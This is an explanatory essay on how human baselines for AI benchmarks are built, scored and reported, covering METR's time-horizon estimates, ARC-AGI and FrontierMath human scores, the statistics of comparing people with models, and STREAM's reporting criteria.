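As models improve, only long tasks can distinguish between them, but long tasks have the fewest measured human times. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, and used estimates for the other 26.

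In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports evaluations of newer public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite. The count of 5 in 31 is for the January suite, not the November one.

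The time required explains much of the gap. Getting three successful times for each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 26 × 3 × 8 = 624 hours, about a quarter of the hours in the original dataset. If half of the attempts failed after a similar amount of work, the total would be about 1,250 hours.

Estimates can be badly wrong, and the people who make them may have a reason to exaggerate. Nobody in METR's pool completed the HCAST contributor's task under the official conditions. The contributor says that METR estimated the task's length mainly from the hours reported by a playtester, whom the contributor had recruited, and that both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor insists that they were honest but doesn't trust the estimates in general.

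METR compared a few time estimates with how long people actually took. The estimates came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that annotators sorted by how long they expected an engineer to need, assuming the engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems rated at under 15 minutes. On two problems rated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which was within the estimated range.

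These errors were concentrated in the easy problems. They made those problems look shorter, which lowered the horizons of weaker models and made later progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues consider the estimates a likely cause of this difference, but six problems are too few to show that the estimates caused all of it.

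METR argues that errors in its estimates barely affect the long-run trend. In one sensitivity analysis, it multiplied the length of every task by a random factor based on the variation in human times, and the results hardly changed. Its tasks also differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time since 2019.

METR acknowledges that this defence is weaker for recent progress. Its researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that systematic errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose those estimates are twice as long as they should be, and that this doubles the newest model's horizon but doesn't affect those of older models. A 10,000-fold range contains about 13 doublings, so one false doubling hardly matters. But in METR's January figures, the horizon rises from 60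 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. That is only 2.4 doublings, so one false doubling would account for about 40% of the progress.

Other choices also matter more at the top of the range. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on early ones.

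Estimated times are common outside METR. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In a follow-up on Transformer, the critic Nathan Witkin objects that many time horizons published for other fields also depend on annotators' guesses.

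A team that can't time every task can check how accurate its estimators are by asking them to estimate how long some already completed tasks took, without showing them the measured times. If they guess an average of 12 hours for tasks that took an average of 8, the team knows roughly how far to correct their other estimates, provided the untimed tasks are similar, which the longest ones may not be.

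### Who the contractors were and what they knew

#### A small and unusual sample

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample for each task is certainly small, and graduates of top universities with experience in machine learning don't represent programmers in general.

METR agrees that the choice of people affects how long tasks appear to take, but the direction of the error depends on whom they are compared with. Its contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so their times underestimate how long that engineer would need. They are probably also slower than top engineers at AI companies, so the same times are too long for that group.

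Kwa and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only contractors in whose abilities they were very confident. For tasks with at least two attempts, they repeated it using the best time and then the worst. They report that their robustness checks left the results largely unchanged. These checks address differences among the people METR hired, but they don't show how a different sort of person would perform, so Witkin's objection still applies to claims about "humans" in general.

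ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose average contractors do the one-hour tasks and excellent ones do the tasks that would take an average contractor 16 hours. If the excellent contractors finish in 8 hours, the long tasks look half as long as they should, and progress on them looks slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

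#### Paid by the hour

Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, which would lengthen the human times and make models look better. METR's bonuses for speed and success give them a reason to work faster. The contractors' early exits suggest that these bonuses may be too strong, and Epoch AI, a research institute, also links some of the failures to pay. METR would need to test different pay schemes on the same tasks to tell how far the two effects cancel out.

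#### Newcomers to the code

Someone who maintains a program knows where a bug is likely to be, while a contractor who has never seen the code has to look for it. When METR compared the two on real problems from one of its own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
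| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files. The AI models METR tried, all from 2024, failed all 30 attempts at it. That would be surprising for a five-minute task but much less so for one that takes an hour and a half. The models' results on the whole set were also consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

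METR replies that a horizon describes work by someone new to the project. Its tasks need little background knowledge, which reduces the problem, but METR warns that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their usual job. If the ratio on these four problems held more widely, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Four problems from one repository can't establish a general ratio, but a manager who reads "two hours" as two hours of an experienced employee's time could expect far too much of an AI system.

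Some of the time people take has little to do with the task itself. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### When a slow task for people is easy for AI

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is broadly true across METR's suite, but a task can take people longer for reasons that don't make it harder for a model. In one experiment, METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files meaningless names, and made the question less specific about where to look. People's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded more often, in 50% of attempts instead of 34%. This was because the original question mentioned an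 "AR report", which didn't match the file's name, and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship was close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Timing people more accurately wouldn't fix this, because even exact times can be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI.

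### RE-Bench's equal time budgets

RE-Bench, also from METR, avoids some of these difficulties by fixing the time and comparing scores. It originally had seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. People were told to get the best score they could in eight hours.

If the five people in the earlier example had taken a test like this, the team would have had five scores after eight hours, instead of three completion times and two failures. It wouldn't have needed to guess how long the two who failed would have taken. It could then have ranked an agent given the same eight hours among the people.

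Early results put leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 between the 10th and 40th percentiles of professional researchers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*. Running an agent several times and keeping its best result raised its rank considerably, though not to the level of the top experts. As with the biology questions, the extra attempts are an advantage unless people get an equivalent. If an agent finishes in one hour, a team could defend giving it eight runs to match a person's eight-hour working day, as long as parallel runs count toward the total.

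To include RE-Bench in its time horizons, METR treats every problem as eight hours long and counts a run as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. By this standard, o3 succeeded in 40% of its runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a couple of months earlier, succeeded in 4%. Unlike the people who did HCAST tasks, these people could use AI tools, so the threshold may be higher than it would be if they had worked without AI.

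Fixed time budgets suit tasks where the score improves gradually with more work. They work badly for tasks like fixing a bug, which a person either finishes or doesn't, because most scores after eight hours might be zero. They also can't show what happens beyond the limit. A researcher who is behind an agent after eight hours might overtake it after 40.

People and agents that work the same number of hours can also cost very different amounts. In 2026, METR proposed comparing them by how much they spend to achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Its metric, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which the two are equally good value. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and let agents spend up to $10,000 per run on computing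 and operating costs. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

The human figures in that comparison were also estimates. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, and the contest's public list of successful improvements leaves that time out.

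## Scoring the results and stating the uncertainty

Suppose 40 people each answer 50 test items and average 62%. The standard deviation of their scores, which measures how much the scores differ, is 12 points, so about two-thirds of the people score between 50% and 74%. An AI system attempts the same items ten times and averages 70%. Its 8-point lead could be good evidence that it outperforms people, or could just reflect who took part, which items the team wrote or how someone marked the answers.

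### Grading without knowing whose answer it is

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but grading written ones takes judgement, and a grader who knows that an answer came from an AI system may be harsher or more generous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends removing anything that identifies the source, shuffling the answers, and using graders who have no other role in the study. Graders should mark every answer with the same rubric (a list of what earns points), which the team should settle before collecting data. If the team has to change the rubric midway, it should report the results under both versions. The guidelines are for uplift trials, but this advice works just as well when the comparison is between people and the AI system itself.

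Graders can sometimes tell from the style of an answer whether a person or an AI wrote it. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study wrote much longer replies than the elite debaters, so a grader could easily have told them apart. A common format and word limit help, as long as participants know about them before they start. Afterwards, the team can ask graders to guess who wrote each answer. If they are right much more often than chance, the grading wasn't really blind.

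At least two people should grade a shared sample of answers so that the team can see how well they agree. The guidelines suggest an intraclass correlation above 0.70, which means that more than 70% of the variation in grades reflects differences between the answers and the rest comes from the graders. Averaging two graders improves this. If one grader's reliability is 0.70, the average of two has a reliability of

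(2 × 0.70) / (1 + 0.70) = 0.82

Graders can agree with each other and still be unfair. If two graders both give the AI system's answers five extra points for fluent prose, they will agree closely, but only three points of an eight-point lead will be real. To check for this, the team could rewrite a few human answers in the AI system's style, without changing their content, and see whether the grades rise. The same check works when a language model grades the answers, although people should also grade a random sample of the human and AI answers to see where the grading model makes mistakes.

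### Errors in the answer key

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5 of the 50 items. If the AI system answered all five correctly and half of the people did, the key lowered the system's score by 10 points and people's by 5. The true scores are 80% and 67%, so the system's lead is 13 points instead of 8.

Errors in the answer key could also make the AI system's score too high. If the question writers used a similar model to draft the key, the system may have earned points for repeating that model's mistakes. If all five of those points are removed, its true score is 60% and people's is still 67%, so the system's 8-point lead becomes a 7-point deficit.

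Items on which most strong participants gave the same "wrong" answer are a good place to look for errors in the answer key. Rechecking only the items that the AI system got wrong can only raise its score, so it is better to give reviewers a mix of disputed and undisputed items without telling them who gave which answer. The team should then regrade the people and the AI system with the corrected key and drop any ambiguous items for both.

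### Average person, best person or anyone at all

After grading the answers, the team has to choose a human score to compare with the AI system's 70%. Suppose 35 of the 50 items are fairly easy and 78% of people get each one right, while only 25% get each of the other 15 right. The average is still 62%, but the team could calculate several other "human scores" from the same data.

| Human score | Value | AI system's position |
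|---|---|---|
| Average person | 62% | 8 points ahead |
| Person at the 90th percentile | 77% | 7 points behind |
| Best of the 40 people | About 88% | 18 points behind |
| Majority vote on each item | 70% | Level |
| Items that at least one person got right | 100% | 30 points behind |

The figures for the 90th percentile and the best person assume that scores follow a bell curve. Under the same assumption, the AI system is (70 − 62) / 12 = 0.67 standard deviations above the average, which puts it near the 75th percentile of participants, so about ten of the 40 people beat it. A team with the actual scores can count how many did. Even then, ten out of 40 is only a rough guide to the wider population, in which the system's rank could plausibly be between the 60th and 86th percentiles.

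The best score and the "solved by anyone" score both depend on how many people took the test. With five participants instead of 40, the best score would average about 76%, and the five together would solve about 93% of the items. The expected average score would still be 62%. *H-ARC* reports that 98.8% of its puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each one, and it expects that share to rise if 1,000 people tried each puzzle.

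A majority vote suits a claim about what a group could do, although members of a real group would talk, and one who knew the answer might persuade the others. Whichever score the team picks, it should summarise the human and AI results in the same way. For example, it should compare the average person with the average run, or "solved by any of ten people" with "solved in any of ten runs".

#### ARC-AGI-2's two human scores

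ARC-AGI-2 is the second version of the puzzles that *H-ARC* studied. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation that runs the benchmark published a table with two human scores when it launched this version (ARC Prize, 2025). The average was 60%, and the score for "at least 2 humans" was 100%.

These figures are compatible because different people solved different tasks. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all.

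The foundation's task selection also guaranteed the 100%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation tested 407 people in person and kept a task only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. For tasks with several test grids, solving one was enough. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

This rule lets in some tasks that very few people can do. If 10% of the population can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

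1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

or 26%. With 50 people it would be 97%. The rule is a sensible way to show that a puzzle has an answer people can find, and it weeds out broken ones. But it is a poor definition of human level. An AI system that scored 70% would be 10 points better than the average participant, yet a reader who looked only at the 100% would think it was far behind people.

The average human score depends on which tasks are counted and how the results are aggregated. Across every candidate task, including those the foundation later rejected, people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. For the final tasks, Chollet and colleagues report 66% of attempted grids, or 75% when they aggregate by task. An AI system that scores 70% is above the first two averages and below the third.

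People who persisted might have done better than the results from Chollet and colleagues suggest. The study counts a task as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds. Participants also earned $5 for each task they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to skip the hard ones.

The launch table lists human scores of 98% on the original puzzles and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tested the original private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. If the table's 98% is one of those scores, the row compares an individual with a panel, so it doesn't show that the new version is slightly easier for people.

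In ARC-AGI-3, players explore small games without instructions, and their scores depend on how few actions they need compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation originally based this baseline on the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set the standard for everyone else. Together with a change to the maximum score per level, the switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

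The foundation also describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", again because at least two people beat each game. In its data on the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

#### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. To obtain a human baseline, Epoch invited about 40 exceptional students and specialists to a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. Epoch removed another problem because a participant had written it.

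Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and that 35% were solved by at least one of the eight teams. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on the benchmark, scored 22%, which was higher than the average team but lower than the eight teams combined.

The model solved 5 problems and the average team solved about 4.4, a lead of less than one problem. The model scored below the teams' combined result, but that gap is hard to interpret because the teams had eight attempts between them and the model had one. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do. Epoch's estimate for these problems is between 20% and 30%.

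Epoch then estimated a baseline for the full benchmark, in which 40% of problems are at the hardest level, compared with 70% in the competition. Adjusting for difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment put o4-mini-medium at about 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch doubts the adjustment for this reason, yet its preferred baseline of 30–50% appears to depend on it. If the adjustment inflated human scores by the same factor as the model's, the average team would score only about 15%.

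### How certain the eight-point lead is

If the team in the invented study tested 40 other people, their average would differ a little from 62%. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

12 / √40 = 1.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the AI system's 8-point lead on these 50 items has an interval of about 4 to 12 points. The average person in this population almost certainly does worse on these items than the system, though about a quarter of individuals do better.

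#### The same items or new ones

Most readers want to know whether an AI system that beats people on 50 test items would also beat them on other items of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and the two need different calculations.

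For a claim about new items, the team subtracts the human score from the AI system's score on each item. The system might lead by 60 points on one item and trail by 40 on another. Suppose these 50 differences have a standard deviation of 35 points. The choice of items then adds a standard error of 35 / √50 = 4.9 points, and combining it with the 1.9 points from the choice of people gives

√(1.9² + 4.9²) = 5.3 points

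The interval now runs from about −2 to 18. The data show that the AI system beats the average person on these items, but they don't settle whether it would on a new set. Both intervals are correct, and a team should say which claim each one supports.

Recruiting more people would barely narrow the wider interval. Going from 40 participants to 400 lowers the standard error only from 5.3 to 5.0. With 200 items and the original 40 people, it falls to 3.1, and the interval becomes about 2 to 14. If each person answers a random 50 of the 200 items, the team collects the same 2,000 human answers and keeps most of the gain in precision.

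#### Why pairing helps

The calculation above is a paired analysis because it compares people and the AI system item by item. Pairing helps when both sides tend to find the same items hard. Suppose people's scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI system's have one of 40, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The standard deviation of the differences is

√(25² + 40² − 2 × 0.5 × 25 × 40) = 35 points

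If the two sides had answered different items, the last term would disappear and the standard deviation would be 47. The team would then need about 91 items per side to match the precision of 50 shared items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons between two AI models for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang that found paired analysis to be several times more powerful, meaning better at detecting real differences.

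#### Two thousand answers from 40 people

Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, and so do answers to the same item, so the 40 × 50 = 2,000 human answers are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent is a common mistake, and here it would give a standard error of only 1.1 points and an interval of about 6 to 10. Statisticians call this design "crossed" because every person answers every item.

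Researchers often make the same mistake when they compare models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing evaluations, states that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. In the invented study, the correct standard error for new items is nearly five times the naive one.

A team can handle the crossed structure with a mixed model, a statistical model that separately estimates how much scores vary between people and between items. Keller and colleagues use these models for AI benchmarks and also estimate how hard each item is. A simpler option is resampling. The team draws 40 people and 50 items at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead. It does this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an approximate interval.

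Items can also come in groups. If the 50 items are five questions on each of ten patients, someone who misreads a patient's case may get all five wrong. The researchers should then resample whole patients instead of single questions. Participants in the FrontierMath competition worked in teams, so the human sample was eight teams rather than 40 individuals.

#### Running the AI system more than once

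An AI system can also give different answers to the same question. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 of its hardest problems, once through the web app and once with its usual testing software. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems each time, including two that it missed in the other run, for a total of eight. Two runs can therefore get the same score by solving different problems. Scores can vary too, and *evalci* notes that two runs of one model sometimes differ in score by more than the published gap between two models.

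The invented AI system's 70% is an average of ten runs. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of ten then has a standard error of 3 / √10 ≈ 0.9 points, which hardly changes the interval of 4 to 12. With only one run, the interval for these items would be about 1 to 15. The spread of 35 points between items already includes variation between runs, so the wider interval for new items needs no further adjustment.

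More runs make the AI system's score more precise, but they don't measure how much people vary. They also cover only one system, so a claim about AI in general would need results from several models.

### How many people are enough

Before recruiting, a team can estimate how many people it needs from the precision it wants. To know the human average on fixed items to within 4 points either way, it needs about

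(2 × 12 / 4)² = 36 people

Knowing it to within 2 points takes four times as many, or 144. The 12 in this formula is the standard deviation, which a team can take from a pilot or an earlier study of similar people.

With only five people, the standard error is 12 / √5 = 5.4 points. The interval also has to extend 2.8 standard errors on each side of the average, instead of about 2, because five scores give a poor estimate of how much people vary. The human average is then uncertain by about ±15 points, and the AI system's lead on these items could be anywhere from −7 to 23 points.

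Five people can still be enough when the gap is very large. If they averaged 20% with the same spread and the AI system scored 70%, the system's lead would be between 35 and 65 points. A team with only five experts can therefore expect to learn whether the system is far ahead or far behind, but probably not which of two similar scores is higher.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean parity

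A team with those five people would find no statistically significant difference between them and the AI system, since the interval of −7 to 23 includes zero. The data are also compatible with a system that is 20 points better than people, so this result would not show that the system performs at human level. Smaller studies are more likely to give a non-significant result, and the trial guidelines warn against reading one as proof of no effect.

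To show parity, a team needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, it decides which differences would be too small to matter, say those under 5 points in either direction. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the AI system is at least 5 points worse and one to rule out that it is at least 5 points better.

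Suppose another AI system scores 63% in the invented study, one point above the human average. On these 50 items, the 90% interval for the difference is about −2 to 4 points, so the team can claim equivalence. For new items of the same kind, the interval is about −8 to 10, which is too wide to show whether the two are equivalent. To settle that with 40 people, the team would need roughly 530 items, even if the difference stayed at exactly one point.

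With a margin of 15 points, many AI systems would count as equivalent to people, including some that are clearly better or worse. The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. If an 8-point drop in accuracy would lead a hospital to reject a diagnostic system, a 10-point margin is too wide.

Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of coached debaters with slowed-down AI systems is an example of evidence for parity. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 1.6 points, so anyone who considers a 2-point difference in persuasion unimportant can reasonably treat the two as equal under those conditions.

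Sometimes a team needs only half of this test. To show that a model is still less capable than an expert, a company should show that the whole interval for the model's lead lies below zero, preferably by some margin. Failing to show that the model beats experts isn't enough, because a study with three experts would fail to detect the lead of many models that do beat them.

### The dispute over small studies

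Researchers disagree about whether small human studies should aim for statistical precision. The main sources on each side are about uplift trials, so their advice needs some adapting for baselines.

For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The paper also asks researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals and to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. It gives three reasons for being this strict: early studies set precedents, researchers have many chances to pick a flattering analysis, and companies and governments may act on the results.

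This standard is demanding. When researchers don't know what effect to expect, the guidelines suggest assuming one of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would then need about 170 to 300 people in each group. The framework's writers acknowledge that some teams will find the requirements hard to meet, and that nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

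In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue for "description over power". They gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task that involved getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

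A standard test for small samples gives the three-to-one gap a p-value of about 0.52. No result from ten people could have met the guidelines' threshold, because even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.008.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for such studies because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI system. For example, while preparing the study, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none, which a success rate wouldn't have revealed.

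Romero-Severson and colleagues are right about the value of such observations, but variation between people is a reason to test more of them. They partly concede this when they write that, other things being equal, a larger study will capture more of the important interactions. The guidelines also ask for interviews, screen recordings and other descriptive evidence. The two sides disagree about whether a study too small for a statistical conclusion is worth running, which depends on what its authors intend to claim.

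Most human baselines exist to support a numerical claim, such as that a model beats the average expert, so the case for precision applies to them too. The sample sizes don't apply directly, because a trial compares two groups of people, while a baseline on fixed items needs only one, since the AI system can easily repeat the test. To detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations under the guidelines' threshold, a baseline would need about 85 to 150 people. In the invented study, 40 people are enough because the lead is larger, at 0.67 standard deviations. The p-value is about 0.0001 for the items tested, well below 0.005, but about 0.13 for new items.

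Describing what participants did is also useful, especially for long expert tasks that only a handful of people will attempt. If five virologists try a week-long task, watching where each one gets stuck may reveal that the instructions were unclear or that a piece of equipment was broken. A single success also proves that a person can do the task. But five virologists are too few to show that a model with a similar score has matched virologists in general.

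The strict threshold, a p-value below 0.005, is less suited to baselines that inform safety decisions. It reduces the risk of announcing that a model beats experts when it doesn't, but it also makes the team more likely to overlook a dangerous model unless they test more people and items. When the result decides whether a company takes extra precautions, that mistake may be much worse than a false alarm. The company could decide in advance to take precautions unless the data rule out expert-level performance, so that a small, inconclusive study leads to more caution.

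## Reporting a baseline and judging a published one

Suppose a company reports the invented biology result by saying only that biologists scored 40% and its AI system scored 80%. Readers can't tell who the biologists were, how long they had, or whether they used a chatbot. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, lists the details the company should add.

Five of STREAM's 28 criteria concern baselines. Three apply if a company has a human baseline and two if it doesn't. For each, a company earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement or one point for meeting a stricter one. Only information in the company's own report on the model counts, even if the paper that introduced the test describes the baseline in full.

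### STREAM's requirements for human baselines

The company must first say how many participants there were and what their qualifications were. For experts, this means their specific field and their education or relevant experience. For full credit, the company must also explain how it recruited participants and disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as hiring every expert from one research group.

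If readers don't know how many people took part, they may trust an average that comes from three people. If they don't know the participants' qualifications, they may take "biologist" to mean a professor when the participants were recent graduates. If they don't know how the company recruited people, they may generalise from one unusual laboratory to a whole profession. For example, biologists from the laboratory that wrote the questions might score 60% instead of 40%, which would halve the AI system's apparent lead.

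The next criterion, on results, requires at least a suitable summary of human performance, such as the mean. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty, a reason for choosing that summary, and a description of any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Without a measure of uncertainty, readers can mistake a chance gap for a real one. If the company doesn't explain its choice of summary, they may assume it was the natural one, when the company might have tried several and published the most flattering.

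Undisclosed differences between the human and AI tests can be just as misleading. SecureBio, which develops biology tests for AI models, notes that its human experts "are often assigned a subset of questions". Readers who don't know this will assume the experts attempted every question. In the invented example, biologists scored 70% in their own specialty but 40% overall, so the AI system's lead could be 10 or 40 points, depending on which score is reported.

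The last criterion for human baselines covers testing conditions. The company must state how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how it motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question. It must mention any problems too, such as signs of low effort. Without these details, readers may mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a human score lowered by poor effort can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

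*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why a report should state which resources participants could use. Its "human baseline" came from 420 people on Prolific, who could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. The result is therefore human-with-AI performance. If the paper hadn't stated what was allowed, readers would probably have assumed that these people worked unaided.

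Good reporting can be brief. In a few paragraphs, *AwarenessBench* (2026) explains that its 36 participants were 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. They received $70 if their work passed quality checks, and the instructions told them to expect up to five hours of work. They could use calculators and dictionaries, but not chatbots or search engines.

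### When there is no human baseline

A company without a human baseline must explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be that the study wasn't feasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it wouldn't have been informative. For example, testing experts would add little if weaker models already score far above them. For full credit, the company must support its reason, perhaps with a rough estimate of the cost. Otherwise, readers may assume that the company carefully considered running a baseline when it had only neglected to do so.

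The company must also offer another way to interpret the score. Otherwise, readers may treat 60% as a mediocre exam mark, even on a test where specialists average 20%. One option is to ask experts which scores would worry them. In STREAM's invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of questions that a score above 65% would be highly concerning.

A developer whose model isn't among the most advanced can instead show that it scores lower than a leading model. This risks what McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect. If each new model only has to look no worse than an increasingly capable rival, all of them could reach a dangerous level without any single comparison revealing it.

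### What well-known baselines left out

Cowley and colleagues found that influential papers had not met some STREAM requirements that may seem too obvious to write down. They examined the evidence behind the AI Index's claim that language models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, which combines several older language tests.

The papers behind two reading tests, WiC and ReCoRD, omitted the number of human participants, and the WiC paper also omitted how they were recruited. Four other papers gave no measure of how much people's scores varied. These included the papers that introduced SuperGLUE and DeBERTa, a model said to have beaten the human score. Two of the four also did not describe the human task in detail.

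To check the AI Index's claim, a reader therefore had to go from the index to the model's paper, then the benchmark's paper, then papers on individual tests, and still would not have found everything. STREAM's rule that only the company's own report counts is meant to prevent this. Cowley and colleagues note that the image classification study with a single human annotator also didn't describe how the annotator was tested. That omission is harder to excuse because the study's title claimed that the classifier was "surpassing human-level performance".

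Published results often lack details of how the AI system was tested, too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same evaluation, the outside group had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. The study didn't examine human baselines, but a careful human score is of limited use if readers don't know how the developer got the AI score it is compared with.

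### An audit of Anthropic's RNA baseline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a good baseline to check against these requirements. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gives participants RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified experiment, and asks them to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has tested 57 people since 2018.

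The table below splits STREAM's three criteria into separate items and applies them to the text of the card.

| Item | Verdict | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Stated | 57 |
| Qualifications | Partly stated | People from the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology, but no degrees or years of experience |
| Recruitment | Partly stated | Dyno has tested people since 2018, but there is no account of how it found or selected them |
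| Human performance statistics | Partly stated | Thresholds at the 75th percentile and the top human score, and human results shaded on a chart, but no human scores in the text |
| Uncertainty in human scores | Absent | Nothing in the text |
| Reason for the choice of statistics | Partly stated | Why Anthropic kept its original scoring measures, but not why it chose the 75th percentile |
| Differences from the AI test | Partly stated | Both time limits, and a warning that one extra AI condition isn't comparable, but not how many attempts people had |
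| Time allowed | Stated | No more than two to three hours |
| Time actually spent | Absent | Nothing |
| Resources | Absent | The models' computing resources, but not what people could use |
| Motivation | Partly stated | A mention that human performance was "incentivized", but not how |

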